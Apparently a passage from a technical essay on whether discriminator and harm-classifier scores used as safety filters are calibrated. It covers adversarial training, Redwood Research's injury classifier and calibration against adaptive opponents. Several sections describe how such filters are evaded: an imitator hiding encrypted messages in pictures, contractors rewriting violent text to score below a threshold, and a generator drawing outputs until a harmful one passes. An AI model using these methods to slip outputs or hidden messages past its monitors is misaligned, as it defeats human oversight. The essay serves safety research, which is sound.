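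Arbital's *Safe training procedures for human-imitators* applies this example to adversarial training. People produce pictures with no messages, the imitator produces pictures with messages, and the discriminator cannot distinguish them. Its best score is 1/2 for every picture, which is perfectly calibrated. The human rate of harm, e, is zero, so the bound implies that no harmful picture will pass. But a filter with a threshold of 0.5 accepts every picture from the imitator, and all of them are harmful.

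The inequality still holds, but the discriminator's score is far from the true density ratio. Suppose a picture has 1,000 of these bits and the encrypted messages use only 2³⁰⁰ of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible patterns. Each pattern that the model uses is then about 2⁷⁰⁰ times as likely under the model as in an ordinary picture. A discriminator with unlimited computing power could detect this by encrypting every possible message and comparing the results, but no real one could. A real discriminator estimates the ratio for the features that it can compute, so the bound covers only harms that those features reveal. For example, Damani and colleagues' discriminator for bug fixes receives the code without the model's reasoning, so its score gives no bound on harm in the reasoning.

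An adversarially trained evaluator does well when outputs are hard to produce but easy to check. The Arbital page on training procedures gives the example of Sudoku. If people always solve the puzzles and the imitator can't, a discriminator that checks the solutions will recognise the imitator's work at once. Hidden messages and plagiarism are easy to produce but hard to detect. Taylor and colleagues imagine a system that writes novels by lightly rewriting existing ones. A reader would recognise the copying if they compared the two books, but might not know which book to look for.

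One response, which they attribute to Christiano, is to have the system submit a report with each output, such as a list of the works a novel draws on. They see no general way to decide what a report should contain, because the overseer would have to anticipate plagiarism, hidden messages and anything else that might go wrong.

*Safe training procedures for human-imitators* compares adversarial training with another approach, in which the imitator states a probability distribution over answers and is scored by the log probability it gave the human's actual answer. This removes the incentive to hide messages, because an imitator that put all its probability on 2³⁰⁰ patterns would give almost every human picture a probability of zero, making its loss infinite. However, the method hardly penalises rare harm. Moving one ten-thousandth of the probability from ordinary answers to harmful ones raises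 the loss by only 0.0001 nats per answer. The Arbital page also notes that it is hard to tell from this score, unlike from the Sudoku check, whether the imitator performs badly in absolute terms.

### Harmless quirks and common human mistakes

Even a discriminator that can detect every relevant feature estimates whether its input is machine-made, not whether it is harmful. The table shows invented shares for people and a model answering medical questions, and the ideal score when the two classes are the same size.

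| Kind of answer | Share of human answers | Share of model answers | Ideal score | Harmful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, in ordinary wording | 0.969 | 0.56 | 0.63 | No |
| Correct, with one of the model's stock phrases | 0.010 | 0.40 | 0.02 | No |
| A dangerous mistake that people also make | 0.020 | 0.02 | 0.50 | Yes |
| A dangerous mistake that people rarely make | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.05 | Yes |

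A filter with c = 10 accepts answers that score at least 0.09, so it rejects the stock phrases and the rare mistake, which together make up 42% of the model's answers. Of the rejected answers, 4.8% are harmful, compared with 3.4% of the accepted ones. The filter therefore discards almost half of the model's answers but barely reduces the risk in the rest. A lower threshold that accepted the rare mistake but still rejected the stock phrases would reject only harmless answers.

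Recalibration could turn these scores into probabilities of harm only if someone labelled the answers for harm. Even then, isotonic recalibration would do poorly, because it assumes that harm becomes more common as answers look more machine-made. It would pool the last three rows and give them all a probability of 9%, which is calibrated but doesn't distinguish a stock phrase from a dangerous mistake.

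The stock phrases are a realistic worry because a discriminator learns whatever separates its two classes. Taylor and colleagues repeat a story from the computer scientist Tom Dietterich about a classifier that identified insects on microscope slides very accurately. His laboratory had prepared the slides for different insects on different days, and the classifier had learned to tell them apart by the size of the air bubbles. *Why Guided Dialog Policy Learning performs well?* (2023) describes an adversarially trained reward estimator that gave large negative values to conversations in which a dialogue system repeated the same exchange without making progress. People rarely do this, so the estimator had correctly identified a machine's habit. That habit makes a system less useful but is not dangerous in itself.

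Christiano's game offers a partial remedy because the human tries to look like the imitator. In the example, people could start using the stock phrases, which would then no longer distinguish the two sources. He notes that this works only if the human can understand what the evaluator responds to, perhaps through detailed feedback or explanations from the evaluator. The remedy also changes the population that defines e. People writing in an unfamiliar style, with the AI assistants Christiano expects them to need, may make mistakes they otherwise wouldn't, so an auditor would have to measure e under those conditions.

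The game does not help with mistakes that people make as often as the model does. Ryan Carey argues in *when to use quantilization* (2019) that designers may forget some possible failures when they write an objective, but should not forget the mistakes they often make themselves. An operator could therefore use explicit checks for common human mistakes and keep the discriminator for failures that people almost never cause. In the table, a check for the common mistake would reduce the harmful share of accepted answers to zero, but the stock phrases would still trigger rejections.

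### Discriminators as alarms

Among methods for detecting unusual inputs, the nearest equivalent to Christiano's filter is a classifier with an extra class for anything that looks wrong. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, tested one as a comparison for their own method. They trained a network to sort the photographs in CIFAR-10 into their ten classes and to put images of house numbers into an eleventh, "unfamiliar" class. They set the threshold so that 95% of CIFAR-10 photographs passed. The network caught 99.6% of new house-number images but 0.0% of the pictures in LSUN, a collection of scenes it had not seen in training.

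Their own method trains the network to give all ten classes equal probability on unfamiliar images, so that low confidence signals an unfamiliar input. When the unfamiliar training images were house numbers, this network also did badly on LSUN. It detected 10.5% of those pictures, compared with 14.0% for a network with ordinary training.

Lee and colleagues therefore use adversarial training to create the unfamiliar examples. Training rewards their generator when the discriminator classifies its image as a training photograph, and also when the classifier gives every class a similar probability. These rewards push the generator toward images at the edge of the training data. With this generator, detection of LSUN pictures rose from 14.0% to 39.1% for the CIFAR-10 network, and from 46.3% to 98.9% for a network trained on house numbers.

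The first of these networks would still make a poor alarm. If 100 of 10,000 images were unfamiliar, it would flag 39 of them, along with 495 of the 9,900 familiar images, so only 7% of its alarms would be correct. Unfamiliar images also aren't necessarily harmful.

The method also modestly improved calibration on familiar images, reducing the CIFAR-10 network's expected calibration error from 18.5% to 14.6%. Temperature scaling, which recalibrates a network by dividing all its logits by one fitted number, reduced the ordinary network's error to 7.1% without adversarial training. Combining the two methods reduced it to 6.2%. These figures measure how well confidence in an image's class is calibrated, but not how often an image with a given confidence is unfamiliar.

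Later work questions whether the generator covers the boundary of the data. Lee and colleagues had shown that it did in a two-dimensional example, but *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2019) points out that their classifier had already trained on unfamiliar points near the data, so it could direct the generator to them. In a new two-dimensional test, with much tuning, the generator's points lay near the data but left parts of the boundary uncovered. *Out-of-distribution Detection in Classifiers via Generation* (2019) makes the same criticism and produces the points by altering training examples directly, which covered the boundary better. A filter's alarm may miss outputs that fall in the uncovered parts.

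*Old is Gold* (Zaheer, Lee and colleagues, 2020) uses the discriminator's score to detect anomalies. The system trains on surveillance video of people walking, then has to flag frames that contain something else, such as a bicycle or a vehicle. The generator reconstructs patches of each frame, and the discriminator scores the reconstructions. With ordinary adversarial training, detection quality varied substantially even between one pass through the data and the next. Stopping too early left the generator undertrained, while stopping too late left a discriminator that could not reliably tell realistic reconstructions from real patches, as the theory predicts near equilibrium.

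Zaheer and colleagues repair the alarm by freezing the generator and briefly retraining the discriminator to separate good reconstructions from bad ones. The good examples are real images and the current generator's reconstructions. Some of the bad examples come from a copy of the generator saved early in training. To make the others, they average two of that copy's reconstructions and pass the result through the current generator. The area under the ROC curve rose from 92.9% to 98.1%, and the results became stable across training. When they left out the last pass through the generator, the area fell to 88.5%, lower than before the retraining. The alarm's performance therefore depended heavily on how closely the artificial failures resembled real ones.

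These areas measure only ranking. Even if the discriminator's patch scores were calibrated, the frame scores would not be, because a frame's score is the highest score of any of its patches. If each of 20 patches independently had a 5% chance of showing something abnormal, there would be a 64% chance that at least one did, but the frame's score would be 0.05.

Kasmanoff and Zalkikar (2025), in *Limitation Learning*, come closest to the goal of catching harmful language. They used GAIL to train a small recurrent network to reply to lines of film dialogue, with a limit of five tokens per line. The discriminator's output D was the probability that a reply came from the network rather than the film, and the reward was −log D. They proposed to look for incoherent or toxic replies that received a high reward, since those would reveal weaknesses that a dialogue system might exploit. Such replies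 would be the discriminator's mistakes, because a high reward means that it rated them as likely to be human.

Kasmanoff and Zalkikar conclude that the discriminator rewarded the presence of words and punctuation, a simpler criterion than good conversation. Some of the lowest-reward replies were strings of question marks, while the highest-reward replies combined words with a question mark. They also scored random sequences of five tokens. Most received low rewards, but a few nonsensical ones scored highly. Such sequences would not normally appear in the films or in the network's output, so the theory does not determine their scores.

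Kasmanoff and Zalkikar present the method as a way to catch harmful replies before deployment, but the failures they show are nonsense and bad punctuation. They had no replies labelled as harmful or harmless and did not measure calibration, so their results don't show how often a reply with a given score is harmful.

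## Classifiers of harm trained on attacks

A harm classifier is trained on examples labeled for harm, so it does not have to infer harm from authorship. Under a proper loss, its ideal score for a text is the share of harmful texts among the training examples it can't distinguish from that text. That share depends on how many harmful examples the developer collected and how the developer found them. Simple arithmetic can correct for the number of harmful examples, but not for examples that came from people trying to fool the classifier.

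### Correcting for the share of harmful examples

Let b be the share of harmful texts in the training data, and let h(x) and g(x) be the frequencies of a text x among harmful and harmless texts. By Bayes' rule, the ideal score s satisfies

s/(1 − s) = b/(1 − b) × h(x)/g(x)

In live traffic with a harmful share b′, the probability of harm s′ satisfies the same equation with b′ in place of b. If h and g are the same in both populations, dividing one equation by the other removes them:

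s′/(1 − s′) = s/(1 − s) × [b′/(1 − b′)] ÷ [b/(1 − b)]

This correction gives the result in the earlier example, where a score of 0.9 learned on half-harmful data means a probability of about 0.9% when one output in 1,000 is harmful. Counting gives the same answer. Suppose an operator screens a million outputs, 1,000 of them harmful, and 9% of the harmful outputs and 1% of the harmless ones score 0.9. Then 90 harmful and 9,990 harmless outputs get this score, so about 0.9% of the outputs with this score (90/10,080) are harmful.

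*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) proves the formula for two classes and uses it to make decisions. An operator who considers a missed harmful output fifty times as bad as a blocked harmless one should block whenever the probability of harm exceeds 1/51, or about 2%. If one output in 1,000 is harmful and the classifier was trained on data that was half harmful, a score of 0.95 corresponds to that 2% probability. Blocking every output that scores above 0.02 would therefore block too many harmless ones.

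The operator may not know the base rate of the traffic. *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) estimates it from the scores. The procedure starts with the training base rate, corrects every score, takes the average corrected score as the new base rate, and repeats until the estimate settles. For example, suppose 90% of harmful texts and 10% of harmless texts score 0.9, and the rest score 0.1. In 1,000 texts of which 100 are harmful, 180 score 0.9 and 820 score 0.1. The first new estimate is the average score, 0.244, and the next are 0.162, 0.132 and 0.117, approaching the true value of 0.10.

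Saerens and colleagues tested the procedure on artificial data with a neural network trained on equal numbers of examples from each class. When the true share of one class was 10%, the procedure estimated 14.7%, and correcting the scores raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%. Using the true share would have given an accuracy of 94.0%.

For the correction, Elkan assumes that only the base rate changes, and Saerens and colleagues assume that whoever assembled the training set chose examples by their class "and not on the basis of x". This second assumption holds if a developer takes 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless texts at random from live traffic, but it fails if the developer collects harmful texts because the classifier scored them low, since the score is a function of x.

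The estimate of the base rate can then be far too low. Suppose the people who write the 100 harmful texts learn to make them all score 0.1. The 900 harmless texts score as before, so 90 texts score 0.9 and 910 score 0.1. Only 9% of the texts now score 0.9, which is less than the 10% expected if none were harmful. The procedure therefore moves its estimate of the base rate towards zero, and all the corrected scores go to zero too. In fact, 11% of the texts that score 0.1 are harmful, and none of those that score 0.9 are.

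### Redwood Research's injury classifier

The AI safety organisation Redwood Research ran a large experiment with this kind of training data, described in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022). A language model read three sentences of fan fiction and wrote the next one. The researchers wanted it never to introduce or worsen an injury, which they defined as anything at least as bad as a bruise or a cut. They left the model unchanged and trained a classifier to filter its sentences. The system drew sentences until the classifier scored one below the threshold, up to a limit of 100 attempts.

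Injuries are rare in ordinary stories, so the researchers selected the first training examples with hand-written rules. One rule matched "sliced" near a word for a weapon, with no words for food nearby. This selection breaks the assumption behind the base-rate correction even without an attacker, because it over-represents injuries that are easy to describe with keywords. About 10% of the 166,210 examples were injurious, and the researchers repeated those up to five times to bring the two classes closer in size. They also counted examples labelled "Unsure" as injurious, which pushes scores up.

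The attacks came in three rounds. Contractors first wrote 1,492 examples from scratch, trying to describe an injury while keeping the score below 0.05. Ziegler and colleagues chose that limit because a score of 0.05 on an injurious text causes a large log loss, about 3.0, and contractors could still get scores that low. GPT-3 then paraphrased these examples into 12,514 more, of which 21% were injurious. In the last round, contractors produced 4,904 examples by editing existing injurious passages. Their tool highlighted the words that most affected the score and listed substitutes by how much each would lower it. In one screenshot, a passage starts at 68% and the contractor has to bring it below 5% while keeping the injury. Contractors saw the exact score throughout, so they could tell which edits were helping.

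The researchers chose the final threshold based on story quality. Contractors compared filtered and unfiltered sentences, and the researchers took the lowest threshold at which the filtered ones still won almost half of the comparisons. The table shows the result for four classifiers, each trained on the same number of examples but with one more set of attacks than the last.

| Training data | Threshold | Injurious test sentences accepted | Estimated injury rate after filtering | Harmless test sentences rejected |
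|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories only (baseline) | 0.174% | 2 of 2,447 | 0.0030% | 25.5% |
| With contractors' own examples | 0.208% | 3 of 2,447 | 0.0049% | 27.0% |
| With paraphrases | 0.174% | 2 of 2,447 | 0.0034% | 27.8% |
| With tool-assisted rewrites | 0.18% | 2 of 2,447 | 0.0022% | 24.5% |

Without a filter, about 2.4% of sentences were injurious. The baseline classifier, which had no adversarial training, cut this to about 0.003%, with a 95% interval of 0 to 0.007% that Ziegler and colleagues suspect should be wider. The differences between the four classifiers are well within the margin of error. The reduction came from a very strict threshold, which this task allowed because a story can continue in many equally good ways.

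If half of the training examples were injurious after the repetition, the base-rate correction converts a threshold of 0.174% to a probability of about 4 in 100,000 on ordinary stories. Without the correction, the threshold would appear to allow about one injury in 600 accepted sentences. An operator who chose this threshold by weighing the two kinds of error would have to consider a missed injury about 23,000 times as bad as a rejected harmless sentence.

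The test results are compatible with the corrected figure. The baseline accepted about 72,700 of the random test sentences, and 2 of them were injurious, or roughly 3 in 100,000. With only two cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 10 in 100,000. The results are weak evidence that the scores were calibrated, and the keyword selection and the "Unsure" labels are reasons to doubt it.

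The average also hides large differences between prompts. Suppose the classifier misses 0.1% of injurious sentences and accepts 75% of harmless ones. For a prompt where 2.4% of the generator's sentences are injurious, 0.003% of accepted sentences will be. For a battle scene where 90% are injurious, the figure is 1.2%, about 360 times as high. The filter has to draw about 13 sentences for the battle scene before it accepts one, and it could miss an injury on each draw. Ziegler and colleagues therefore gave more weight to prompts with many rejections when they estimated the injury rate. Unless the classifier fully accounts for the prompt, the same low score can mean quite different risks for different prompts.

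### Nine times as many errors

In a forum discussion early in the project, one of Redwood's researchers suggested that if the system accepts only texts it rates at least 99% safe, people should label texts just inside that limit. If the model is calibrated, a text rated 99.1% safe has a 0.9% chance of being injurious and a text rated 99.9% safe has a 0.1% chance, so errors are nine times as common among texts with the lower rating. The same researcher described the classifier at the time as extremely uncalibrated, with texts it gave a 10% chance of injury having a much lower actual chance.

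The factor of nine can be right even if the scores are not calibrated. A change in the base rate multiplies all odds by the same number, so the odds for these two scores still differ by a factor of nine. If the real probabilities were 0.018% and 0.002%, labellers would still find nine times as many errors in the first group, though they would have to read far more texts to find any. The advice fails if the odds are wrong by different factors at different scores, as can happen under attack.

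One commenter objected that labellers should concentrate on texts rated 50% safe, because the classifier is least certain about them. Another replied that lowering an injurious text's rating from 50% to 0% doesn't change the system's decision to reject it, while lowering it from 99.1% to 98.9% prevents an error. The first commenter pointed out that every text is either injurious or not, so the percentage describes the classifier's uncertainty, not how violent the text is.

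Attacks can make a calibrated score very inaccurate. Suppose a classifier assigns a 0.1% probability of harm to each text in a large group it cannot distinguish, and one in 1,000 of them is harmful. The score is correct for a text drawn at random from the group. But an attacker who can tell which texts are harmful will submit only those, and each will still score 0.1%.

Ziegler and colleagues also noticed that log loss is poorly matched to filtering. Raising the score of an injurious text from 1% to 2% lowers the log loss by as much as raising it from 50% to 100%, but with a threshold of 2%, only the first change affects whether the text is blocked. They tried squared error and their own loss functions that concentrated on the threshold. The resulting classifiers behaved much like the original, so giving up a proper loss brought little benefit, at least in this project.

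### What the attacks did to the scores

Adversarial training made the classifier harder to fool. In the conference version of the paper, Ziegler and colleagues report that contractors with the rewriting tool needed 13 minutes on average to find a successful attack on the baseline and 26 minutes on the final classifier. Without the tool, the times were 20 and 44 minutes. The tool therefore made attacks less than twice as fast, although an informal test with a single contractor, reported in the first version, had suggested that it made them ten times as fast.

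Each rewrite collected for the final test scored below the threshold of the classifier it was written against, and so below about 0.2%, but labellers judged 84% of the rewrites injurious. The base-rate correction cannot account for this. Changing the injurious share from one half to 84% multiplies the odds by 5.25, which would raise a score of 0.2% to only about 1%. The correction fails because it assumes that injurious texts are equally likely to get a low score among ordinary sentences and among rewrites. Only 2 in 2,447 ordinary injurious sentences scored below the baseline's threshold, while all of the injurious rewrites scored below the threshold of their target.

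The 84% figure is uncertain. Because of a misunderstanding with the company that supplied them, the labellers had to choose "Yes" or "No", so many borderline cases were labelled "Yes". Two labellers disagreed on 10.2% of the attack texts, compared with 0.4% of random ones. A typical rewrite only hints at an injury. In one, a character who has just cut someone's throat tells a companion "you made it look so damned easy yesterday". But even if half of the "Yes" labels were wrong, the share of injurious texts would be about 200 times the score.

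Adding such texts to the training data changes the ideal score, and the change depends on whether the classifier can recognise them as attacks. Suppose the ordinary data contain 10,000 passages of indirect dialogue, 10 of them harmful, and the developer adds 100 rewrites in the same style, 60 of them harmful. If the classifier can't distinguish the rewrites from the ordinary passages, the ideal score for all of them is 70/10,100, or about 0.7%. That is seven times the actual rate of harm in the ordinary passages (0.1%) and far below the rate in the rewrites (60%).

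If the rewrites have some recognisable feature, such as odd word choices left by the substitution tool, the ideal scores are 0.1% for ordinary passages and 60% for rewrites, and both are calibrated. However, the classifier has then learned to recognise the work of these particular attackers, and a new attack without the odd words would score 0.1%. Daniel Ziegler, writing as dmz (2022) in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project [Redwood Research]*, suspects that much of the measured gain in robustness came from learning to recognise particular attackers' work.

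The real classifier did not reach either ideal. At a threshold of 0.5, dmz found that it classified more than 99% of held-out rewrites as harmless, although the paper lists 67% of them as injurious. dmz attributes this to a small model that could not learn much from about 6,000 adversarial examples. Yet at their strict thresholds, Ziegler and colleagues found that each classifier missed very few held-out examples of any kind of attack it had trained on. Most of the injurious rewrites must therefore have scored between about 0.2% and 50%, which was high enough for the filter to reject them but far below the actual frequency of injury.

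Recalibration would help only if the operator knew which population a text came from. About 9% of the random test sentences that the baseline rejected were injurious, compared with at least two-thirds of the held-out rewrites, which the final classifier also mostly rejected. A recalibration map fitted to the random sentences would give the rewrites probabilities that are much too low, and one fitted to the rewrites would give ordinary fiction probabilities that are too high. To fit one map to a mixture of the two, the developer would have to guess how common attacks will be.

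### The researchers' reassessment

Redwood had hoped for a system that never described an injury, as far as anyone could tell. dmz writes that the project "fell well short of that target" and that the first announcement was too positive. Random sampling still turned up failures, and adversarial training had not made them rarer. After the paper appeared, a colleague took around 40 minutes with the rewriting tool to produce a passage in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier gave it a 0.10% probability of being injurious, below all four thresholds. In *17*, an episode of a podcast about AI safety, Ziegler told Filan that the results were "a little bit disappointing" compared with the original hopes.

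dmz does not regard this as proof that the approach fails, because the team could have run the training better. The contractors had instructions to push the score as low as possible, so they wrote borderline injuries, and the classifier saw few of the blatant kind. The team also updated the classifier only once while collecting attacks with the final tool, which let contractors reuse the same few tricks. With more frequent updates, attacks with recognisable features would have stopped working, and contractors would have had to write texts that looked like ordinary stories.

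In a reply to dmz's post, Quintin Pope reported that GPT-3 misclassified the exploding-eyes passage when asked directly, but usually got it right when told to go through the text step by step. Nate Thomas of Redwood answered that this was unsurprising, since the attack was aimed at another model, and that the relevant test is how easily people can find failures in a model they are attacking. When an attacker selects a text for its low score under one classifier and cannot query a second, the second classifier's score may still be informative. This protection is only partial, since attacks on Redwood's final classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier ones, which shared its base model and most of its training data.

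### Training for the worst case

More rounds of attack and retraining would bring the project closer to a game in which each side responds to the other's best move. We can use game theory to work out what the score would then estimate. In the simplest case, the opponent can choose only the base rate. For this case, Saerens and colleagues mention the min-max criterion, which uses the decision rule for the least favourable base rate instead of estimating the actual one.

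The classifier in the earlier example, which scores 90% of harmful texts 0.9 and 90% of harmless texts 0.1, shows how much this caution can increase the loss. For log loss, the least favourable base rate is one half, by symmetry, and the uncorrected scores of 0.9 and 0.1 are calibrated only at that rate. Their average loss is 0.325 for harmful and harmless texts alike, so no base rate can make it worse. If only one text in 1,000 is harmful, corrected scores would have an average loss below 0.008.

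Perturbation training, the method that Mądry and colleagues wrote as a minimum over a maximum, gives the opponent more freedom. The attacker sees each example and its label and may alter the input within a permitted set. Altering the examples turns the ordinary distribution into another distribution Q. Suppose the game has a saddle point, which is a classifier f* and an attacker's distribution Q* such that neither side can gain by changing its choice alone:

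E_Q[L(f*)] ≤ E_Q*[L(f*)] ≤ E_Q*[L(f)] for every permitted Q and every f

The inequality on the right means f* has the lowest expected loss on Q*. If L is a proper loss, then for every input x that can occur under Q*, f*(x) is the true conditional probability of a positive label under Q*. So the classifier's score is a probability among inputs that the attacker has altered. The inequality on the left means Q* is the attacker's best choice. With log loss, this is the distribution under which the labels are hardest to predict from the inputs.

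To see the effect on ordinary inputs, take two equally common inputs, u and v, with true probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The attacker can move either one to a third point, m, or leave it in place. If everything moves to m, half of the examples there are positive, so the best score at m is 0.5. If the classifier then scored u at 0.9, the attacker would move the positive examples from u to m, where their loss is 0.69, and leave the negative ones at u, where their loss is 2.30. The higher score at u therefore wouldn't reduce the loss on the positive examples. Lowering it to 0.5 reduces the loss on the negative examples to 0.69, and going below 0.5 would increase the loss on the positive ones. The same reasoning applies to v, so the best score is 0.5 at all three points.

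Because each input here occurs with both labels, the scores must be 0.5. When all examples at one point were positive and all those at the other were negative, the worst-case loss left the scores at the unaltered points undetermined.

The constant score of 0.5 is calibrated on ordinary data, but it no longer distinguishes cases with a probability of 0.9 from those with a probability of 0.1, and recalibration cannot restore that distinction. The average log loss has risen from 0.325 to 0.693.

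Miscalibration appears when attackers can alter only some examples. Suppose 500 texts are openly aggressive, 450 of them harmful, and another 500 are polite, 50 of them harmful. The people who wrote 100 of the harmful aggressive texts can rewrite them politely. After they do, 350 of the 400 aggressive texts and 150 of the 600 polite ones are harmful, so worst-case training leads to scores of 0.875 and 0.25. The table compares these scores with the actual frequencies of harm when different numbers of people rewrite their texts.

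| People who rewrite | Harmful share of aggressive texts (score 0.875) | Harmful share of polite texts (score 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.875 | 0.25 |
| 200 | 0.83 | 0.36 |

The classifier's score for polite texts is two and a half times too high on a day without attackers, and too low if twice as many people as expected can rewrite their texts. An operator could recalibrate on ordinary traffic and get scores of 0.90 and 0.10, but these would understate the risk of polite texts when the attackers returned.

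How much perturbation training distorts the scores depends on which alterations the developer allows. If the attacker could move u only to points that no example from v can reach, the best score at u and at those points would still be 0.9. As the developer allows more alterations, the attacker can move more inputs with different true probabilities to the same point, and their scores move closer together. Two developers who train on the same data with different limits can therefore get different scores for the same unaltered text, each optimal for the attacker that developer assumed.

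Ziegler and colleagues combined two kinds of adversarial training in Redwood's classifiers, adding the contractors' texts to the training data and slightly perturbing the inputs during training. The mathematical game fixes the set of possible attacks in advance, but the contractors could alter a text in any way that kept the injury, so the attacks depended on what they thought of. Training showed no sign of nearing a saddle point when the project ended, since contractors could still find a new failure in under half an hour. The scores therefore reflected a mixture of keyword-selected stories and the attacks found so far, with no guarantee of calibration on either ordinary fiction or the next attack.

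## Calibration when the other side adapts

Redwood's contractors searched by hand for injuries that the classifier scored low, and a program can do the same kind of search much faster. In the earlier example, a large group of outputs has a calibrated score of 0.1%, so one in 1,000 is harmful. If a generator can recognise the harmful ones, it can keep drawing from the group until it finds one and submit only that one, so almost everything it submits is harmful.

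How far the true share rises depends on how many outputs the generator draws and how it chooses among them. Suppose it draws n outputs with this score and submits one. A generator that selects for evasion submits a harmful output whenever it has drawn one, which happens with probability 1 − 0.999ⁿ. An ordinary chatbot might instead submit the output that users would rate highest. Suppose 1% of the harmless outputs and 50% of the harmful ones would get top marks, perhaps because bad medical advice often promises a quick cure. The chatbot picks at random among the outputs with top marks, or among all n if there are none.

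| Outputs drawn (n) | Harmful share with deliberate evasion | Harmful share when users' ratings decide |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 3.1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 4.8% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% | 4.8% |

Deliberate evasion pushes the harmful share of outputs towards 100%. Ordinary optimisation raises it no higher than 4.8%, the harmful share among outputs with top marks, which is still almost 50 times the score of 0.1%. If ratings were unrelated to harm, the share would stay at 0.1% however many outputs there were to choose from. Picking one of n outputs can make any output at most n times as likely, so the share can't exceed n × 0.1%, the same limit that applies to a quantilizer.

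If a filter's scores are exactly calibrated, they stay calibrated when a generator selects outputs by score alone. The generator can submit the lowest-scoring of n independent outputs, and one in 1,000 of those scored 0.1% will still be harmful, because the selection used no information about harm beyond the score. But selection can magnify small errors in rare scores. Suppose one output in 1,000 mistakenly gets a score near zero, lower than any correctly scored output, and a fifth of these mis-scored outputs are harmful. The mistake adds only 0.0002 to the expected calibration error. But the lowest-scoring of 1,000 outputs is mis-scored 63% of the time, so about 13% of the submitted outputs are harmful.

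### An opponent who makes every forecast wrong

Most of the theory on adaptive opponents is about weather forecasting. Each day a forecaster announces a probability p of rain, and an opponent then decides whether it rains. In *Good randomized sequential probability forecasting is always possible*, Vovk and Shafer (2005) describe an opponent who makes it rain only when p is below 0.5, an example they trace back at least to Putnam in 1963. It then always rains after forecasts below 0.5 and never after other forecasts, so each forecast differs from the observed frequency by at least 0.5. More data or a better model would not help, as long as the opponent knows p before choosing.

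Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, used a milder opponent to answer a question of Dawid's. Dawid had shown that a forecaster who updates beliefs by the rules of probability must be certain of being calibrated in the long run, and he asked whether some set of initial beliefs would in fact produce calibrated forecasts whatever the weather. Oakes chose a function f with f(a) ≠ a for every forecast a, and supposed that it rains with probability f(a) whenever the forecast is a. The rain frequency on those days approaches f(a), so the forecaster is miscalibrated at every value. *Approachability, Regret and Calibration; implications and equivalences* (2013) credits Oakes and Dawid with the general conclusion that no deterministic procedure can be calibrated against every opponent.

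A filter has one advantage over the weather forecaster because it receives the text before giving a score, and the text is already harmful or harmless. The attacker can choose only among texts that the classifier can't tell apart. Within such a group, an attacker who can compute the scores can submit harmful texts when the score is below 0.5 and harmless ones when it is above. An attacker who only wants to get harmful texts through can leave out the harmless ones, which are useful mainly to someone who wants the operator to stop trusting the filter.

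### Forecasts drawn at random

Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, proved that a forecaster who may randomise can be calibrated against any sequence of outcomes, even when an opponent chooses outcomes in response to past forecasts. According to Hart (2022), in *Calibrated Forecasts*, Foster and Vohra's paper was rejected many times on the grounds that its claim could not be true, and appeared seven years after the technical report.

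Randomness helps the forecaster against Vovk and Shafer's opponent. For example, the forecaster can toss a coin each day to choose between announcing 0.49 and 0.51. The opponent has to choose the weather before seeing the coin, so it rains about equally often after each forecast. If it rains on half of the days, both forecasts are off by only 0.01. If it rains more often, both forecasts are too low, and the forecaster can move to a higher pair.

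Hart's proof begins with an easier problem, in which the forecaster knows the opponent's strategy, including the odds of any random choices. The forecaster can then work out each day's probability of rain and announce it, rounded to the nearest of N evenly spaced values. Rounding causes an error of at most 1/(2N). Chance adds to the error, since it may not rain on exactly 70% of the days that have a 70% probability. Over T days, the error from chance is at most ½√(N/T) on average. With T = N³, the two bounds add up to 1/N.

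A real forecaster doesn't know the opponent's strategy, so the proof uses von Neumann's minimax theorem. By this theorem, if one player in a finite game has a good enough reply to each random strategy of the other, that player also has a single random strategy that is good enough against all of them. The forecaster therefore has one strategy with an expected error of at most 1/N against every opponent. Lowering this bound to 0.1 takes 1,000 days, and lowering it to 0.001 takes a billion.

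The proof shows that the strategy exists without constructing it, but *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) describes a family of explicit procedures that choose each forecast to offset past errors. If the only test is whether the average forecast matches the average outcome, the forecaster just repeats the last outcome, announcing 1 after a rainy day and 0 after a dry one. Over T days, the two averages then differ by at most 1/T, whatever the opponent does. For stricter tests, the forecaster adds up past errors, giving more weight to those from similar cases and similar forecasts, and chooses a forecast p that makes the sum zero. If no p does, the forecast is 0 or 1.

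This procedure uses no randomness and works even if the opponent sees p, as long as the tests change continuously with p. A continuous test cannot treat 0.499 and 0.501 as unrelated forecasts, so the result is consistent with Oakes. Suppose a filter alternates between these two scores, and an attacker submits a harmful text whenever the score is 0.499 and a harmless one whenever it is 0.501. The calibration error is 0.501 when measured separately for each score, but the smooth calibration error that Błasiok and colleagues use is only about 0.0005. With a threshold of 0.5, the filter would pass every harmful text and block every harmless one, so an operator who uses a threshold can't rely on the smooth measure for scores near that threshold.

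Gupta and Ramdas (2022), in *Faster online calibration without randomization*, avoid randomness in another way. Their forecaster announces two nearby probabilities, and only the one closer to the outcome counts. The calibration error then falls as 1/T, up to a small tolerance. The operator faces the same drawback, since a threshold may lie between the two probabilities.

### How many labels it takes

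Researchers usually state these guarantees as the total error after T rounds, which is the average error times T. Hart's bound on the total grows as T^(2/3), the same rate as Foster and Vohra's. That rate was the best known for over two decades, until *Breaking the T^(2/3) Barrier for Sequential Calibration* (Dagan, Golowich and colleagues, 2024) lowered the exponent by a small, unspecified amount.

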